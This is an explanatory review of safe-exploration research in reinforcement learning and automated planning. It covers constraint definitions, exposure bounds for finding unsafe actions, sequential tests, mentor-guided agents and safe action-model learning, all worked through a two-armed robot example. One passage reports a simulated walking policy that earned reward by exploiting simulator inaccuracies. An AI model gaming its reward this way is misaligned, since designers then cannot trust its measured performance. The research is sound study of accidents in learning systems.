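# Safe exploration: how agents learn which combinations of their actions cause harm

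## What does it mean to learn which actions cause harm?

Safe exploration is a research problem in machine learning and robotics. It concerns agents that must learn what their actions do and can cause damage while learning. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or the controller of a gas turbine. Most of the work belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Because the agent learns by trying actions, a designer cannot forbid trials altogether and can only limit which ones the agent makes or how much total harm they cause.

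Suppose a robot on a workbench has two arms and twenty commands, such as extending the left arm, extending the right arm, opening a gripper and turning a wrist. Extending either arm alone is harmless, but if both extend at once they collide. The robot isn't told this. After each trial it receives a damage signal, an observation that is 1 if damage occurred and 0 if not. It has to work out from these signals that the two commands cause damage only in combination.

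The usual formal description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a suite of small test environments from DeepMind, gives the standard version. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a starting state and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. For the two-armed robot, the state is the position of both arms and of whatever lies on the bench. An action is whatever the robot does in one time step. Because the robot has several motors, this can be a joint action, a set of commands that it executes at the same time. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The robot does not know the transition function. An agent explores when it takes actions that look suboptimal given what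 it knows, in order to learn from them.

### Combinations, failures and damage

People use "a dangerous combination of actions" to mean several things. The arms collide because of actions taken at the same time. In other cases, the order matters. The robot can safely leave a glass on a bench by opening its gripper and then raising its arm, but if it raises the arm first, the glass breaks when the gripper opens. Sometimes a single action is dangerous because of the state in which the robot takes it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) similarly describes dangerous actions as those that damage the learner or another system when the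 learner executes them in some states.

The boundaries between these cases depend on what the state includes. Suppose a robot extended its left arm an hour ago, kept it there, and now extends its right arm, so the two collide. If the state includes the left arm's position, extending the right arm is a single action that is harmful in that state, and a precondition (a rule about when an action is allowed) can prevent it. If the robot has no position sensor, the same collision looks like the result of a harmful sequence of two actions an hour apart. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent could treat every harmful sequence as a harmful action in a particular state, but only if it has a complete description of the state.

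Failure also differs from damage. A failure is an attempted action that does not take effect, while damage is a harmful outcome with lasting consequences. When an agent in the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues tries to walk into a wall, it stays where it is and loses one time step. In their island environment, the robot is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. An agent can repeat failures and learn from them with little loss, but damage may end its learning altogether.

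Some damage is reversible. If the robot's two arms knock each other out of alignment and a calibration routine corrects them, the robot loses only a few minutes. A mechanic could replace a cracked gearbox, but the robot cannot undo the damage with any sequence of its twenty commands. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, use "non-safe" only for trials that cause an irrecoverable loss, such as the breakage of a machine or a threat to life. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that exceeding a motor's torque limit even once can damage the hardware irreversibly. A change can also be irreversible without breaking anything. In another gridworld, the agent can push a box into a corner from which it can never retrieve it, and Leike and colleagues subtract 10 points for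 this in a score that the agent does not see.

Damage can also build up. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, tracks the "health" of the robot and each object, lowering it for impact, compression, heat or spilled water. A damage signal of 0 or 1 discards this history. If ten light knocks crack a gearbox, the signal may turn to 1 only at the tenth, and the robot will tend to attribute the damage to its last action.

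Worse, damage can become unavoidable before there is any sign of it. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from it. Their test case is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel yields more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming wrecks the turbine. The controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at high fuel the humming nearly doubles each step. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2, their formula gives a reward of about 3.5, far above the fatal threshold of −1, so an agent that judged states by their present reward would rate this one as excellent. Yet even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from there, the next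 three rewards are 2.8, 1.5 and −1.2. No other choice of actions avoids a fatal transition within those three steps.

### Random trial in simulators and on hardware

The textbook way to explore is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action it currently rates highest. Suppose the two-armed robot issues two different commands at every step, and one of the 190 possible pairs makes the arms collide. With ε at 0.1, the random part of the rule picks that pair about once in 1,900 steps. This continues even after the robot has learned that the pair is bad, because a uniform random choice ignores what the robot has learned.

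At one collision every 1,900 steps, the two-armed robot would collide about 5,300 times in ten million steps, and training can take longer than that. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait. In a simulator, each collision requires only a reset. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 9,634 falls during the training of a simulated four-legged robot, even with a recovery controller that had caught 97% of falls in a separate test. On hardware, the same amount of practice would take months of continuous running, with a person standing by to pick the robot up, and the robot would probably wear out or break before it finished.

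This is why researchers commonly train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to the machine. Doing so does not remove the problem, because simulators are inaccurate and policies exploit the inaccuracies. In *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot for research, a policy earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the robot's feet very fast, which the real robot could not reproduce. Some learning on the machine is therefore attractive, and researchers do a fair amount of it. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three physical platforms.

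Random trial is tolerable on hardware whose builders have already removed the harmful actions. The Open Ant has large motors for its size, but its joint limits prevent its legs from striking each other. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that has a protective reflex triggered by high current and can run for weeks without human help. A mechanical stop would likewise keep the two arms on the workbench from colliding, but somebody has to know about the collision before fitting the stop. Amodei and colleagues argue that hard-coded protection in general works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which they doubt will be true of an agent that runs a power grid.

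### What counts as safe

Researchers can disagree about what safe exploration requires. Under the strictest definition, the agent must never violate a constraint, meaning that it never exceeds a stated safety limit. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) writes the limit as h(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state, and requires it to hold at every time step indefinitely. The paper treats this as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general, because every policy the agent uses while learning must be safe, as well as the final one. An agent with no prior knowledge could meet this requirement only by luck, so these methods give it some knowledge to start with. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) begins with a set of states and actions known to be safe, and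 its algorithm works outwards to similar ones.

A weaker reading allows a small risk. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version in which the agent must stay in the safe set (the states that count as safe) for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, one run in twenty may contain a collision, and a run with fifty collisions counts the same as a run with one.

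Others assign each step a cost, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and require the expected sum of costs to stay below a budget. The two arms may then collide occasionally, as long as the average total stays within that budget.

The remaining definition is about getting back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the observation that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, the property that an agent can reach any state from any other, so that it can eventually make good every mistake. Physical systems mostly lack this property. Their alternative runs as follows. The agent sets out from a home state, and someone recalls it at an unknown moment. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring it home with probability at least δ. (Here δ is the chance of success, so a high value is the strict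 one, the reverse of the convention above.)

Two of their counter-examples show why the wording must be careful. In one, the same action in the same state begins both a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and one that is certain to end in a trap. An action therefore can't always be labelled safe or unsafe on its own, because its safety can depend on what the agent does next. In the other, the agent thinks two worlds equally likely, and the way home runs through a different place in each, so it can be sure that a way home exists without knowing which one to take. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that does well enough across all the worlds the agent considers possible. They also prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check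 efficiently, but this leaves some safe territory unexplored.

These definitions can't be ranked from lax to strict. The owner of the two-armed robot might consider four standards: no collision ever; at most a 5% chance of any collision in a day; at most two expected collisions a day; and at least a 90% chance of getting both arms back to their rest position. Three ways the robot could behave compare against these standards as follows.

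| Behaviour of the robot | No collision | Low probability | Bounded total | Able to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps its arms together lightly once every day, and always gets back | Breaks | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
| On 4 days in 100 gets into a loop and taps them together 100 times, then gets back | Breaks | Meets | Breaks | Meets |
| Never collides, but each day wedges an arm in a shelf and cannot withdraw it | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |

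In the two middle columns, the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to connect the two kinds of constraint. A budget of 0.05 expected collisions a day would therefore have guaranteed the 5% limit. The converse does not hold, because the looping robot meets the 5% limit with a 4% chance of a collision, yet its expected number of collisions is four.

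### Where the term comes from

In 2008 Hans and colleagues, who worked mostly at Siemens, set out to "define and address the problem of safe exploration", with industrial plants in mind. Surveys in 2014 and 2015 collected the scattered literature. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided it into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores, for example by giving it demonstrations or a teacher. They defined the field as requiring safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" leaves open whether an agent must be safe while it is learning, which the strict reading of safe exploration requires. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues made safe exploration one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, which introduced it to readers concerned with AI in general rather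 than with specific applications such as turbines or helicopters.

Recent surveys classify formulations of safety by the form of the constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues treat a limit on expected total cost as the default. They also list limits that hold at every instant, limits on the probability of failure, limits on risk measures such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and rules in temporal logic ("always avoid this region unless that happens"), and they mention treating safety as one objective among several. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations by whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole run, whether it must hold on average, with high probability or with certainty, and whether it may change over time. The ability to return home is not one of the seven, and their theory does not cover it.

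They also record whether each published method comes with a proof of safety during training, a proof only for the finished policy, or no proof. Of the 17 works they list on learning by interaction under a constraint on an expected total, one has a guarantee that covers training. Of the eight under a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step, seven have such a guarantee.

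## How many trials does it take to find one unsafe action?

The simplest version of the problem has no states. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly picks one action from a fixed list, and the result depends only on that action. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit in which each action has a fixed probability μ of causing damage, which the agent does not know. After each trial, the agent learns only whether damage occurred. In the strict version of the problem, an action is unsafe if its μ is above zero.

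The agent starts with a list of all its actions, picks from the list, and removes an action the first time it causes damage. It never removes a harmless action, and it eventually removes every unsafe one if it keeps trying all the actions that remain.

Suppose the two-armed robot chooses among ten joint actions, seven of them harmless. Of the other three, extending both arms always makes them collide (μ = 1), extending one arm while swinging the other makes them collide half the time (μ = 0.5), and lifting a box with both grippers strains a wrist one time in twenty (μ = 0.05).

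### Exposure and waiting time

Castellano and colleagues measure an agent's risk by its exposure, the number of trials in which it chose an unsafe action, whether or not damage followed. Let N be the expected exposure from one unsafe action, which is the average number of times the agent must try it until the first damage. The agent makes at least one trial, and with probability 1 − μ that trial causes no damage and the agent needs another N trials on average. So N = 1 + (1 − μ)N, which gives N = 1/μ. The total expected exposure is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over all the unsafe actions.

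For the robot, the sum is 1 + 2 + 20 = 23. If the process runs to its end, damage occurs exactly three times, because each unsafe action causes damage once and is then removed from the list. The other 20 trials in the expected exposure are of unsafe actions but cause no damage.

The bound does not depend on how many harmless actions there are, or on the order in which the agent tries things. The unsafe actions that cause damage least often contribute most to it. An action with μ = 0.001 would add 1,000 to the expected exposure and still cause only one damage event, so under this rule exposure can greatly overstate the harm. Castellano and colleagues contrast exposure with regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. In ordinary bandits regret grows without limit, because the agent has to keep retrying actions that look inferior in case it has misjudged them. Under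 the strict definition, a single damage event proves that an action is unsafe, so the agent never has to try it again.

Finding all the unsafe actions takes much longer than 23 trials, because most of the robot's trials are of harmless actions. Suppose it picks uniformly from a list that began with K actions, M of them unsafe, and each unsafe action causes damage with probability at least μ_low. Once i unsafe actions have been removed, K − i actions remain, of which M − i are unsafe. The next trial then causes damage with probability at least μ_low(M − i)/(K − i), so the average wait for damage is at most (K − i)/(μ_low(M − i)) trials. For the robot's three unsafe actions, these bounds add up to 20 × (10/3 + 9/2 + 8/1), or about 317 trials.

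The published theorem replaces this sum with a simpler formula, (M + (K − M) log(M + 1))/μ_low, which gives about 254 for the robot. The last step of the proof is wrong because it assumes that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M is smaller than log(M + 1), when it is always larger (1.83 against 1.39 when M is 3). If all three unsafe actions had a damage probability of 0.05, the expected time would be 317 trials, so 254 can't be a valid upper limit in general. The expected time is still finite after this error is corrected.

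Both figures are too high for this example because they are calculated as if every unsafe action were as hard to catch as the wrist strain. Working through the possible orders of discovery gives a true average of about 164 trials, 141 of them on harmless actions. Nearly all of the trials are spent finding the wrist strain. Once the two collisions are ruled out, eight actions remain. The robot picks the box lift once in eight trials, and the lift does damage once in twenty lifts, so finding the strain takes another 160 trials on average.

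These figures are averages, and a designer may want more assurance. For a 95% chance of having found everything, Castellano and colleagues multiply their time bound by 1 + log(1/0.05), which is about four. With the corrected sum, that gives roughly 1,270 trials.

### What clean trials prove

The robot cannot tell when it has found every unsafe action, because it doesn't know how many there are or how rarely they cause damage. An unsafe action that hasn't caused damage yet looks the same to it as a harmless one. For example, the box lift has a 36% chance of passing twenty trials without straining the wrist.

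Medical researchers face the same problem when they give a new treatment to a few patients and none is harmed. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, calculate how high the probability of harm could still be. If that probability is π, the chance that all n patients escape harm is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for π gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large.

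| Clean trials in a row | Exact upper limit on the damage probability | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.150 |
| 60 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The approximation has been in the medical literature since 1975 and appears in regulatory guidance, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. It can be useful even with few patients if the question is modest. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, a researcher can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. They warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

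A robot needs 59 trials of an action without damage to conclude that the action's probability of causing damage is below 5%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below one in a thousand. It has to test each action separately. If a robot had a hundred actions that each did damage 5% of the time, about five of them would get through 59 trials without doing any, and that number would rise as the number of possible combinations grew.

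The rule also depends on someone noticing any harm that occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects before interpreting a count of zero. A robot with no sensor in its wrist could complete sixty lifts with no recorded damage while the wrist was wearing out. That wear would also raise the probability of damage over time, so the early lifts would be weak evidence about the later ones.

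### Allowing some damage

A designer who insists on zero damage also can't calculate the bound on exposure before the trials begin, because it depends on damage probabilities that nobody knows. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), which contains an earlier version of the bandit analysis, points out this problem and avoids it by tolerating a little damage. The designer sets a limit, say 0.1, and an action is unsafe only if its damage probability exceeds that limit.

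A single damage event then no longer shows that an action is unsafe, since a tolerable action may cause one too. The agent needs a statistical test, so the researchers adapt Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. The test has two further settings, the slack and the error tolerance α. The slack is a gap below the limit. With a slack of 0.05, the test compares the hypotheses that an action does damage 10% of the time and that it does so 5% of the time. The error tolerance, here also 0.05, is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting an action whose damage rate is at or below the lower of these two figures.

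For each action, the agent tracks how many times likelier the results so far would be if the action did damage in 10% of trials rather than 5%. This ratio starts at 1. A damage event multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a clean trial multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, so it takes about thirteen clean trials to cancel one damage event. The agent drops the action when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20. If an action does damage every time, the agent drops it after five trials, since the ratio is 16 after four and 32 after five.

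Some tolerable actions will also be ruled out because, by chance, they do damage unusually often in the trials. This happens at most 5% of the time. Any run of results that brings the ratio to 20 is at least twenty times likelier for a 10% action than for a 5% action. Together, all such runs have a probability of at most 1 for the 10% action, so they have a probability of at most 1/20 for the 5% action. Actions that never do damage are never ruled out, because their ratio only falls.

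Wald's original test can declare an action either safe or unsafe, but this version can only declare it unsafe, and it keeps monitoring every action it has not dropped. It also gives no guarantee about how often it keeps actions with damage probabilities between 0.05 and 0.1. A designer could narrow this range by reducing the slack, but the two hypotheses would then be harder to tell apart and the test would take longer to drop unsafe actions, and with no slack the ratio would never change.

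The hardest unsafe action to detect is one just above the limit. For this case, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of trials by 1 + log(1/α)/D, where D is the average rise per trial in the logarithm of the ratio for an action exactly at the limit. With the settings above, D is about 0.0207 and the formula gives 146 trials. This is too low because the proof treats the final trial as average, when it must be a damage event, since only damage raises the ratio. Correcting for this raises the bound to about 179. Unlike the sum of 1/μ, this bound depends only on numbers the designer chooses.

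Under the two rules, the robot's three damaging actions fare as follows.

| Damage probability | Strict rule: average trials before removal | Strict rule: damage events | Sequential test: average trials before removal | Sequential test: average damage events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | about 10 | about 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | at least 95% likely never to be removed | 1 in every 20 trials, without end |

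The relaxed rule therefore makes sense for light knocks that a calibration routine can correct, but very little sense for serious damage such as a cracked gearbox. The robot's arms collide about ten times under the relaxed rule before it gives up both combinations of actions that cause collisions, compared with twice under the strict rule. It will probably also go on straining its wrist indefinitely, and none of those strains count towards its exposure, because the box lift is now classed as safe.

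Castellano and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 simulated actions with damage probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so about half were above the limit of 0.1. Over 16 runs, a larger slack or tolerance led to fewer trials of unsafe actions, but the test also rejected more of the tolerable actions, as the theory predicts. They also show that the strict rule is an extreme case of the test. When the slack equals the limit, only a damage probability of zero counts as safe, and one damage event makes the ratio infinite.

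### Surviving the first damage

Both rules assume that the robot keeps working as before after it is damaged. With ten actions to choose from, the robot's first damage comes after six or seven trials on average. If that damage breaks the robot, it can't use what it learned about that one unsafe action. Even if each damage event has only a 20% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving all three is about 50%. The same researchers have extended their method to damage that occurs some steps after the action that caused it, but the extension also learns only from damage that has already happened.

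Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much bleaker result about a more ambitious kind of agent. Their agents live in environments that never restart, where what happens next may depend on the whole history, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is lenient in one respect, because an agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if no other policy would do better from there.

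The paper's main theorem is that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and some fixed course of action, started from that situation, would bring the event about within a set number of steps with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's word, "incapacitated".

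Suppose the robot has extended both arms a hundred times, surviving a collision each time, and decides never to do it again. Everything it has seen so far is consistent with an environment in which the hundred-and-first attempt brings the highest possible reward for ever. That environment is absurd, but a computer could simulate it, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. Such an agent can therefore never stop trying, and the proof applies the same argument to every course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. If one course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving it m times is at most 0.99^m, which approaches zero as m grows.

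The argument needs one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent already assured of such reward would have nothing to gain by trying anything else. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time, and note that the three best-known designs of asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when the assumption fails.

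The theorem has limited implications for real robots. It gives no timescale, and a robot that is taken out of service after five years may never reach the fatal trial. "Incapacitated" can also describe something benign. If an engineer fits a stop that keeps the robot's arms apart, a collision becomes inaccessible, but nobody would call the robot incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. They have in mind agents that act in the world at large, where losing access to everything dangerous would mean losing access to much else. The theorem also does not apply to agents that may stop trying an action for good. The strict bandit rule drops an action after one damage event, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but that one event still has to occur.

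It can be rational for an agent to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. An agent that weighs the probabilities correctly will try the second action early in its life. If it has tried at step 100 and got nothing, it does better never to try again, even though it may be missing the higher reward forever.

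### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, given its current beliefs, but sometimes it defers to the mentor, who chooses instead. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from watching for a while, both about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. Because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, there is a limit to how much it can learn, so the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

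Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be, provided that Mentee's planning horizon does not keep growing over time. Mentee may do better, because it can act differently from the mentor once it has learned how the environment works.

An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with squares that dispense rewards and traps that deduct 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The comparison somewhat favours Mentee, since only it could draw on a mentor who knew where every trap was, though the method is designed to work with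 such a mentor.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but there is no such assurance about its other actions. Cohen and colleagues concede that it could generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Their guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has wedged both arms irretrievably in a shelf, the mentor could do no better from there.

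*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores an agent by its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, for the same sequence of situations. This standard is demanding because small risks multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers a version that adds up the shortfalls at each step instead, which suits damage that accumulates without ending the run.

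Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty. They also show that total regret and the rate of asking can both fall to zero as the run gets longer, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes do little harm. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it never needs to see any damage.

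The agent also has to know when an old answer still applies. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the two. That is reasonable when risk rises gradually. It could be a poor fit for the two-armed robot, because extending the second arm can be safe in one position and cause a collision a centimetre away. The assumption can still hold if the constant of proportionality is large enough, or if the robot represents those two positions as far apart, but then it can infer little about one position from the mentor's answer in the other.

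## How does knowledge of failures make a plan safe?

The bandit rules give each action the same risk in every situation. But a robot has to carry out sequences of commands, and whether one command works often depends on what the earlier ones did. Researchers in automated planning therefore describe each command by two lists. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot can execute it, and its effects are the facts that it changes. For "extend the right arm", one precondition is that the left arm is retracted, and the effect is that the right arm is extended. The lists for all the commands form an action model. A program called a planner takes an action model, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a plan. A plan is a sequence of commands that leads to the goal, with each command's preconditions met when the robot reaches that command.

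Engineers usually write action models by hand, which is slow and error-prone. An agent can also learn one. Most learning methods use trial and error, in which the agent plans with its current guess and revises the guess when a command fails. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers cases where a failure would be unacceptable, such as a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient. The learner in the paper uses records of plans that worked, perhaps because a human operator was at the controls, and runs no trials of its own. The records include the full state before and after each command.

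The learner must produce a safe action model. Whenever such a model permits a command in a state, the command works there and leads to the state the model predicts.

### Learning from commands that worked

The method is now called Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, a name from *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021). For each command, the learner starts with every possible fact listed as a precondition and no effects listed. It then goes through each time the command worked. If a fact was false just beforehand, the command doesn't need it, so the learner deletes it from the preconditions. If a fact was false before and true afterwards, the learner adds it to the effects.

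Suppose the two-armed robot has a force limit that stops an arm at first contact and moves it back, so a blocked extension fails without doing damage. The state consists of five two-valued facts: whether each arm is extended, whether the right gripper is open, whether the right wrist is level, and whether there is a box on the bench. The learner starts with all ten values as preconditions of "extend the right arm". No state could satisfy that list, so the command is forbidden in every state. Each of three successful trials began with both arms retracted and the right wrist level, and changed only the position of the right arm.

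| Trial | Gripper and bench beforehand | Deleted from the preconditions | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper open, box on bench | Right arm extended, left arm extended, wrist turned, gripper closed, no box | Right arm retracted, left arm retracted, wrist level, gripper open, box on bench |
| 2 | Gripper closed, box on bench | Gripper open | Right arm retracted, left arm retracted, wrist level, box on bench |
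| 3 | Gripper closed, no box | Box on bench | Right arm retracted, left arm retracted, wrist level |

The robot will now never extend its right arm while the left one is out, although it has never seen the arms touch.

Every plan made with these lists will execute as predicted. A true precondition must have held each time the command worked, so no successful trial can remove it from the list. The learned list therefore includes all the true preconditions, and perhaps some others, so any state that satisfies the list also satisfies the true preconditions.

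A command might have an effect that no trial revealed. For example, extending the right arm might also level the wrist, but nobody would have noticed because the wrist was already level in all three trials. An effect can stay hidden this way only if the fact it makes true was already true before every trial, and such a fact is still on the list of preconditions. The model therefore permits the command only when the wrist is already level, so the hidden effect changes nothing. Each command in a plan then leads to the predicted state, and the next command starts from that state, until the plan reaches the goal.

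The proof assumes that commands have no random outcomes, that the learner sees every relevant fact, and that the preconditions are a plain list of facts that must all hold. The last assumption is a serious limitation for an agent that has to learn about dangerous combinations. Suppose the arms have room to pass each other unless a box is on the bench between them. The right arm can then extend if the left arm is retracted or the box is absent, and a plain list cannot express that "or". A fourth trial with the left arm out and no box would succeed, so the learner would delete "left arm retracted", having already deleted "no box". The model would then permit an extension with the left arm out and the box in place, and the arms would collide. A designer could restore the guarantee by making "left arm out with a box on the bench" a single fact, but would have to know that this pair mattered or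 else include every pair of values, which comes to 40 pairs for five facts with two values each.

### Tasks left without a plan

The wrist's position doesn't affect whether the right arm can extend, but "wrist level" is on the list because the wrist happened to be level each time. If a task requires the robot to extend that arm with the wrist turned, the planner will find no plan.

Learned models contain many such accidents. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) reports several from experiments on standard planning problems. In one learned model, a planetary rover had to be equipped for soil analysis before it could transmit data about rocks. In another, a truck could not drive while empty. In a Minecraft task where the goal was to make a pogo stick, the model required for every action that the agent not yet have a pogo stick, because every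 record ended once the agent had made one.

A cleverer learner could not safely drop these conditions using the same records. Juba and colleagues prove that SAM learning produces the most permissive action model that is safe given what the learner has seen. The three trials don't distinguish "left arm retracted" from "wrist level". An action model in which both are true preconditions fits all the trials, so any learner that dropped either one would risk producing an unsafe plan.

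More records make the model more permissive, and Stern and Juba calculate how many are enough. Let |A| be the number of commands, |X| the number of state variables and d the largest number of values that a variable can take. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will solve all but a share ε of new solvable tasks if the number m of observed plans satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d) (|A|/ε) (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)).

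For twenty commands and five two-valued variables, with ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to about 8,100 plans. The number of plans affects only how many tasks the robot can solve. Any plan it finds is safe, even if it has seen only one record.

The proof divides ε equally between two problems. First, a task may need a command that appears in none of the records. Commands that appear in fewer than ε/(2|A|) of all plans can be neglected, because together they affect at most ε/2 of the tasks. The formula makes it unlikely that a more common command is missing from all m records. Second, the lists of preconditions may be too strict. A set of lists that would block at least ε/2 of all plans survives only if none of the m records contradicts it, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε/2)^m. Stern and Juba multiply this by the number of possible sets of lists. They slightly undercount these sets,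 because they allow d possibilities for each variable and leave out the possibility that a list does not mention the variable. The formula is loose enough to cover this undercount for the robot with up to 16 variables. With more variables, the proof needs ln(d + 1) instead of ln d.

The bound also assumes that the new tasks come from the same source as the recorded ones. If a robot has watched 8,100 plans for clearing a bench, the bound gives no guarantee about stacking shelves. A report that no plan exists can also be unreliable. If nine tasks in ten are solvable and the planner fails to find a plan for 5% of those, a plan exists in 31% of the cases where it reports none.

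Juba and colleagues reduce the number of records needed by applying what the robot learns about one command to similar ones. If "extend" is a single command that takes an arm as its parameter, a trial with the left arm also teaches the robot about the right one. In their example of a truck that delivers packages, one journey from A to B to C is enough to learn the preconditions and effects of driving between any two places. They calculate that 324 plans would suffice in this example for 5% error and 95% confidence. In experiments on twelve benchmark domains, at most two plans were enough to recover the real action model, so the bound is very cautious. The method depends on the designer correctly judging which commands are alike. If one arm has a longer reach, the robot could conclude from trials with the other that a movement is safe when it would cause a collision.

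### Limits on numbers

Let L and R be the extensions of the left and right arms in centimetres, and suppose the command "extend the right arm by 10 cm" works whenever L + R is at most 90. The robot doesn't know this limit, but it has seen the command work at (L, R) = (0, 0), (60, 0) and (0, 60).

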